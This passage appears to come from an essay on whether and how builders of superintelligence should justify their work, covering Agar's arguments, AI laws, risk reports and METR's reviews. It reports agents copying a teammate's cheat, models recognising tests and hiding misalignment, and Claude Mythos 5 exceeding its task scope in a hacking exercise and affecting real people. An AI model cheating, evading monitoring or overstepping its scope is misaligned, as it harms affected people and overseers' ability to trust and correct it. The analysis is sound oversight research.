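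The philosopher Agar (2016) argues in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* that fear of superintelligence is no reason to make anyone wait. He concedes that nobody knows how to control one, but he thinks people can rationally expect to solve that problem, just as they could expect batteries to improve. The best electric car of 2015 could go 435 kilometres on one charge, and city planners could safely assume that later ones would go further, because battery engineers only had to keep doing what they were doing. Agar contrasts this with problems that people can't rationally expect to solve, such as inventing time travel, which nobody should count on by building a cage for a live Tyrannosaurus.

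His reason is that machines will become agents gradually. Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first machines that make such plans to make them badly. If a cancer-research system formed the goal of giving people cancer, it might start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, and somebody would notice and fix it. Developers would get many chances to make such fixes before any machine was good enough to hide what it was doing.

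Ten years later, part of this looks right. Agents did arrive gradually, the early ones were clumsy, and developers have corrected faults after seeing them, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. But Agar expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", and a neural network has no line of code that contains its goal. He also expected AIs to restrain one another, but most of Vaid's agents copied a teammate's cheat after seeing it accepted. And people can correct only the faults they notice, and noticing them gets harder as models get better at recognising tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Experience so far supports Agar's claim that people can correct early agents, but it doesn't show that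 the corrections will still work on a superintelligence.

Agar also argues that the benefits justify some risk. Going for a run slightly raises your chance of dying of a heart attack that morning, but it can still be sensible because exercise makes you healthier. In his view, AI research raises the risk of extinction by an unfriendly superintelligence from zero to low, but it could also help with cancer, climate change and poverty.

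Unlike a runner, who takes the risk for her own health, an AI company takes it on behalf of everybody. The promised benefits may also not require superintelligence. Agar's main example is a proposed program that would find patterns in data about cancer patients, which sounds like a specialised system. The Future of Life Institute likewise says that AI tools could help solve the most pressing problems without superintelligence. Other problems, such as climate change, are hard largely because governments and companies would have to act against their short-term interests, and a cleverer plan might not persuade them to.

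As a rough calculation, suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of the about 60 million deaths that occur each year. If it arrived a year later, about 0.75% of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would die in the meantime. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the superintelligence would prevent only deaths from cancer, about 10 million a year, the reduction would need to be more than 0.125 points.

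Agar would answer that a delay wouldn't lower the risk at all. He expects the solution to come from progress in AI, so a delay would postpone the solution. If he is right, people would die because of the delay, with no benefit. Chen and colleagues' results partly count against this view, because their methods for reducing bad behaviour in small models also worked on somewhat larger ones. Researchers can evidently learn some of what they need without building anything more capable, though nobody knows how much.

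Builders often also argue that someone else will build superintelligence anyway, and less carefully. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether this makes it right to go ahead. But he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on a greater one, to do everything they can to change the circumstances that seem to force them into it. In a reply included in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly raises the standard for the whole industry. He thinks this works much better if the company is among the leaders.

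Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes everyone hurry, and this adds six percentage points whoever wins, the risk is 21% and the company should have stayed out. A builder who argues that joining the race reduces the risk should therefore provide evidence about its effect on its rivals as well as about its own precautions.

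### Justifying the capability at all

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories agree on little else. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists five Nobel laureates, two former national security officials and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in a poll released with the statement, 64% of respondents agreed with it and 5% supported the status quo. The campaigners published the poll themselves, but the margin is wide.

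The statement puts the burden of proof on builders, but people can sign it without believing that the danger is inherent. Someone who thought no superintelligence could be safe would have no reason to include conditions for lifting the ban. A good enough design could satisfy the safety condition. The public support condition is closer to the worry about owners, because it gives people outside the companies a say in whether the project goes ahead.

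Both conditions are vague. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or which ones count. Consensus may also be impossible to reach about a machine that nobody has built, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice. Supporters can reply that engineers agree about many things before building them, because they have theories that predict how those things will behave. If nobody has such a theory for superintelligence, that seems like a reason to wait.

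Regulators enforcing a ban would also have to act on early signs that a company is getting close, because by the time a system clearly outperformed everyone at nearly everything, it could be too late to forbid it. Anthropic already has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If specialists can disagree about this after a model exists, a legal limit would probably have to rest on something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training.

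The statement has no legal force, and Miotti was still calling for a ban in 2026.

### Laws about uses and laws about models

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires builders to justify particular systems. For most systems, the duties depend on the use the provider intends. The Act bans a few uses and classes others as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

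Intended purpose is a poor guide to a model that people can use for almost anything, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026.

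This division suits a product like MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical system, which is a general model in a specialised role. The seller of the medical product answers for the diagnosis, and the developer of the model answers for what else it can do. The division works less well for autonomy, which often comes from software that a third company adds. A firm that gives a general model the tools to write and run code for days may have no high-risk purpose under the Act, so it may not have to explain much about the autonomy it has created. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes or national security, so it doesn't reach some of the owners with the most power to do harm.

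California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers who have trained a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before they release a new model, they must report its intended uses and summarise their risk assessments. They must also give the state a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines catastrophic risks as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

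SB 53 doesn't set a maximum level of risk or require developers to get permission to proceed. Its largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a covered large developer's revenue. It requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but this gives them a reason to promise less. As Mowshowitz recounts, the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with nothing binding about how the company uses models internally. Calvin also objected that the main policy no longer committed Anthropic to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

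Amodei also says that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. But a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law, and may weaken SB 53. Calvin thinks the bill would also make it very hard for the federal government to block an AI company's system.

### Examining a justification

A safety case demands more than disclosure because it has to argue for a conclusion, and other people can challenge that argument. Test results alone will rarely be enough. Under a common rule of thumb, if a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that it acts catastrophically in fewer than one in a million tasks would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure, and the model would have to be unable to tell the tests from real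 use. A builder also needs to argue why the system behaves as it does. Bengio's team is trying to provide such an argument for the Scientist AI, its proposed predictor without goals.

AI companies have mostly published something less ambitious than a safety case. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set out to describe the existing level of risk from Anthropic's models, which they found to be very low but not negligible. This finding doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable or who should decide.

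Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its argument about misalignment in eight numbered claims. One, about capability, is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret. Others are about the models' dispositions, such as the claim that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report lists several ways the argument could fail, such as a sudden change in capabilities as models grow, or models recognising tests more often than the company believes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded summary, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

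In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In terms of D(c, k), they accepted Anthropic's claims about capability c more readily than its claims about construction k.

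Suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model is capable of causing one, it has a hidden goal that would lead it to, and the safeguards fail. If the chances are 2%, 10% and 30%, each given the ones before, the risk is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.06%. Now suppose the next model is much more capable, and the 2% becomes 50%. The risk rises 25-fold, to 1.5%, even though the training and safeguards are just as good as before. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why limited capability becomes a weaker justification as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on this justification a year earlier, when the models were much weaker.

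METR's reviewers found the evidence for good construction inadequate, and the argument for safety seems to rest mostly on the system's lack of ability. A company that plans to build something much more capable can't reuse that part of the argument, which the reviewers found most convincing. Someone who thinks the danger is inherent could take the review as support, but that goes a little too far, because inadequate evidence for good construction doesn't show that good construction is impossible.

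The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, although it removed nothing. METR saw much more for a later assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

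Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. The article responds to Amodei's commitment in September to give outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

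METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claim about the risk from automated research. METR's lack of power is a bigger weakness than any reluctance to object. It can only publish its objections, whereas a British regulator who rejects an oil platform's safety case can stop the platform from operating.

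### Published values and who can overrule them

Several companies now publish documents describing how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes it as a set of behavioural boundaries for the models the company builds itself. Mustafa Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

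THE Journal, an education-technology magazine, reported that month that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at any task they can complete only by getting around the rules. This directly addresses the worry about instrumental goals, because developers must give up some usefulness for control.

Outsiders can test a model against a published code. For example, a researcher could give a Microsoft model one of Vaid's programming problems with a faulty test and see whether it reports the fault or cheats. Without a code, the company could say it had never intended the model to behave differently. But the code justifies only the behaviour Microsoft wants, and provides little evidence about whether training will produce it. Microsoft had not used the draft in training before publishing it. Revell (2026), in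 *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document should guide development from 2027.

"Human control" also doesn't specify which humans are in control. A model that accepted every correction from its owner would be under human control even if the owner were a tyrant, so people worried about the concentration of power need a more specific answer. A company could list who may change the model's instructions, which orders the model should refuse even from company executives, and which outside body could stop the company from using the model.

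Laws and codes cover this least. SB 53 helps a little by protecting employees who report dangers, since they may be the first to learn that an executive is misusing a system. Investors can have the opposite effect. In October 2026, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The sale would give more people a financial interest in how the company uses its models. Shareholders can overrule a chief executive, but there is no reason to expect them to do so on behalf of people who own no shares.

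### A protein-design tool and a general agent

These demands should apply very differently to different builders. Imagine one company is building a protein design tool. A scientist describes the shape or function a protein should have, and the tool returns sequences that might work. Another company is building a general agent that can use a computer, write software, send messages and pursue a project for weeks.

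| Question | Protein-design tool | General autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Why create this capability? | Owes a short answer about new medicines and materials, and a longer one about toxins and viruses | Owes a full answer, including why several narrower tools would not be enough |
| What did training reward? | Owes evidence that the designs work, and a list of what the training data left out | Owes evidence that the agent doesn't cheat, deceive or resist correction, including when it can't tell a test from real use |
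| What can it do without approval? | Owes little, as long as people choose which designs to make | Owes limits on access, spending and running time, and proof that they hold |
| Who may use it, and for what? | Owes checks on users and on orders for dangerous sequences | Owes safeguards for every field in which the agent is competent |
| Whom does it serve, and who can overrule them? | Owes the name of a responsible laboratory or company, which outside regulators can inspect | Owes a list of who can instruct, correct and stop it, and of orders it will refuse from anyone |
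| When must the builder answer again? | When the tool covers new kinds of molecule or gains access to laboratory equipment | With each more capable model, and whenever someone adds tools or permissions |

The tool's builder should have to justify almost nothing about rebellion, because a system that returns sequences has no way to resist its owner, for much the same reason that Stockfish doesn't. But the builder should have to give a serious answer about misuse. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues, including several Microsoft researchers, used AI tools to redesign known toxins. They found that the software DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders missed many of the new versions. Updated software caught most of them, but not all.

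Some developers also limit what the model learns. Before openly releasing a version of ESM3, a protein model, its developers removed sequences from viruses and from listed toxins from the training data. Other builders could be asked to do the same or explain why they haven't. If Nielsen is right that useful and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate, this filtering will give only limited protection, and a builder may also have to explain why it should release the tool to everyone instead of only to known laboratories.

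The builder of a general agent needs a long answer for every row, and a recent incident shows why good intentions aren't enough. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off, so the rate of about one in five doesn't show how often an ordinary customer would see this. But a builder who says "the agent will stay within its task" must give evidence for that claim and say which safeguards it depends on.

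Existing law follows this division only roughly. A general agent built on a leading model would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk and under SB 53. Both laws would largely miss the protein tool. ESM3's largest version took about 10²⁴ operations to train, well below either law's threshold, and neither law treats a model that works only with proteins as general. The EU's Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Leaving out the tool is reasonable for a law about losing control of AI, but it means the companies that make DNA must deal with the most serious question about the tool.

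The two columns no longer apply separately if someone connects the systems. A general agent could write the request, choose among the sequences the protein tool returned, order the DNA and direct a laboratory robot to make it. The original builders may not have planned this. Whoever connects the systems creates the autonomy, and should have to answer the questions in the agent's column about the combined system before switching it on. Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence is a useful warning sign here, because connecting the systems adds autonomy and generality to a tool that was safe partly because it lacked them.
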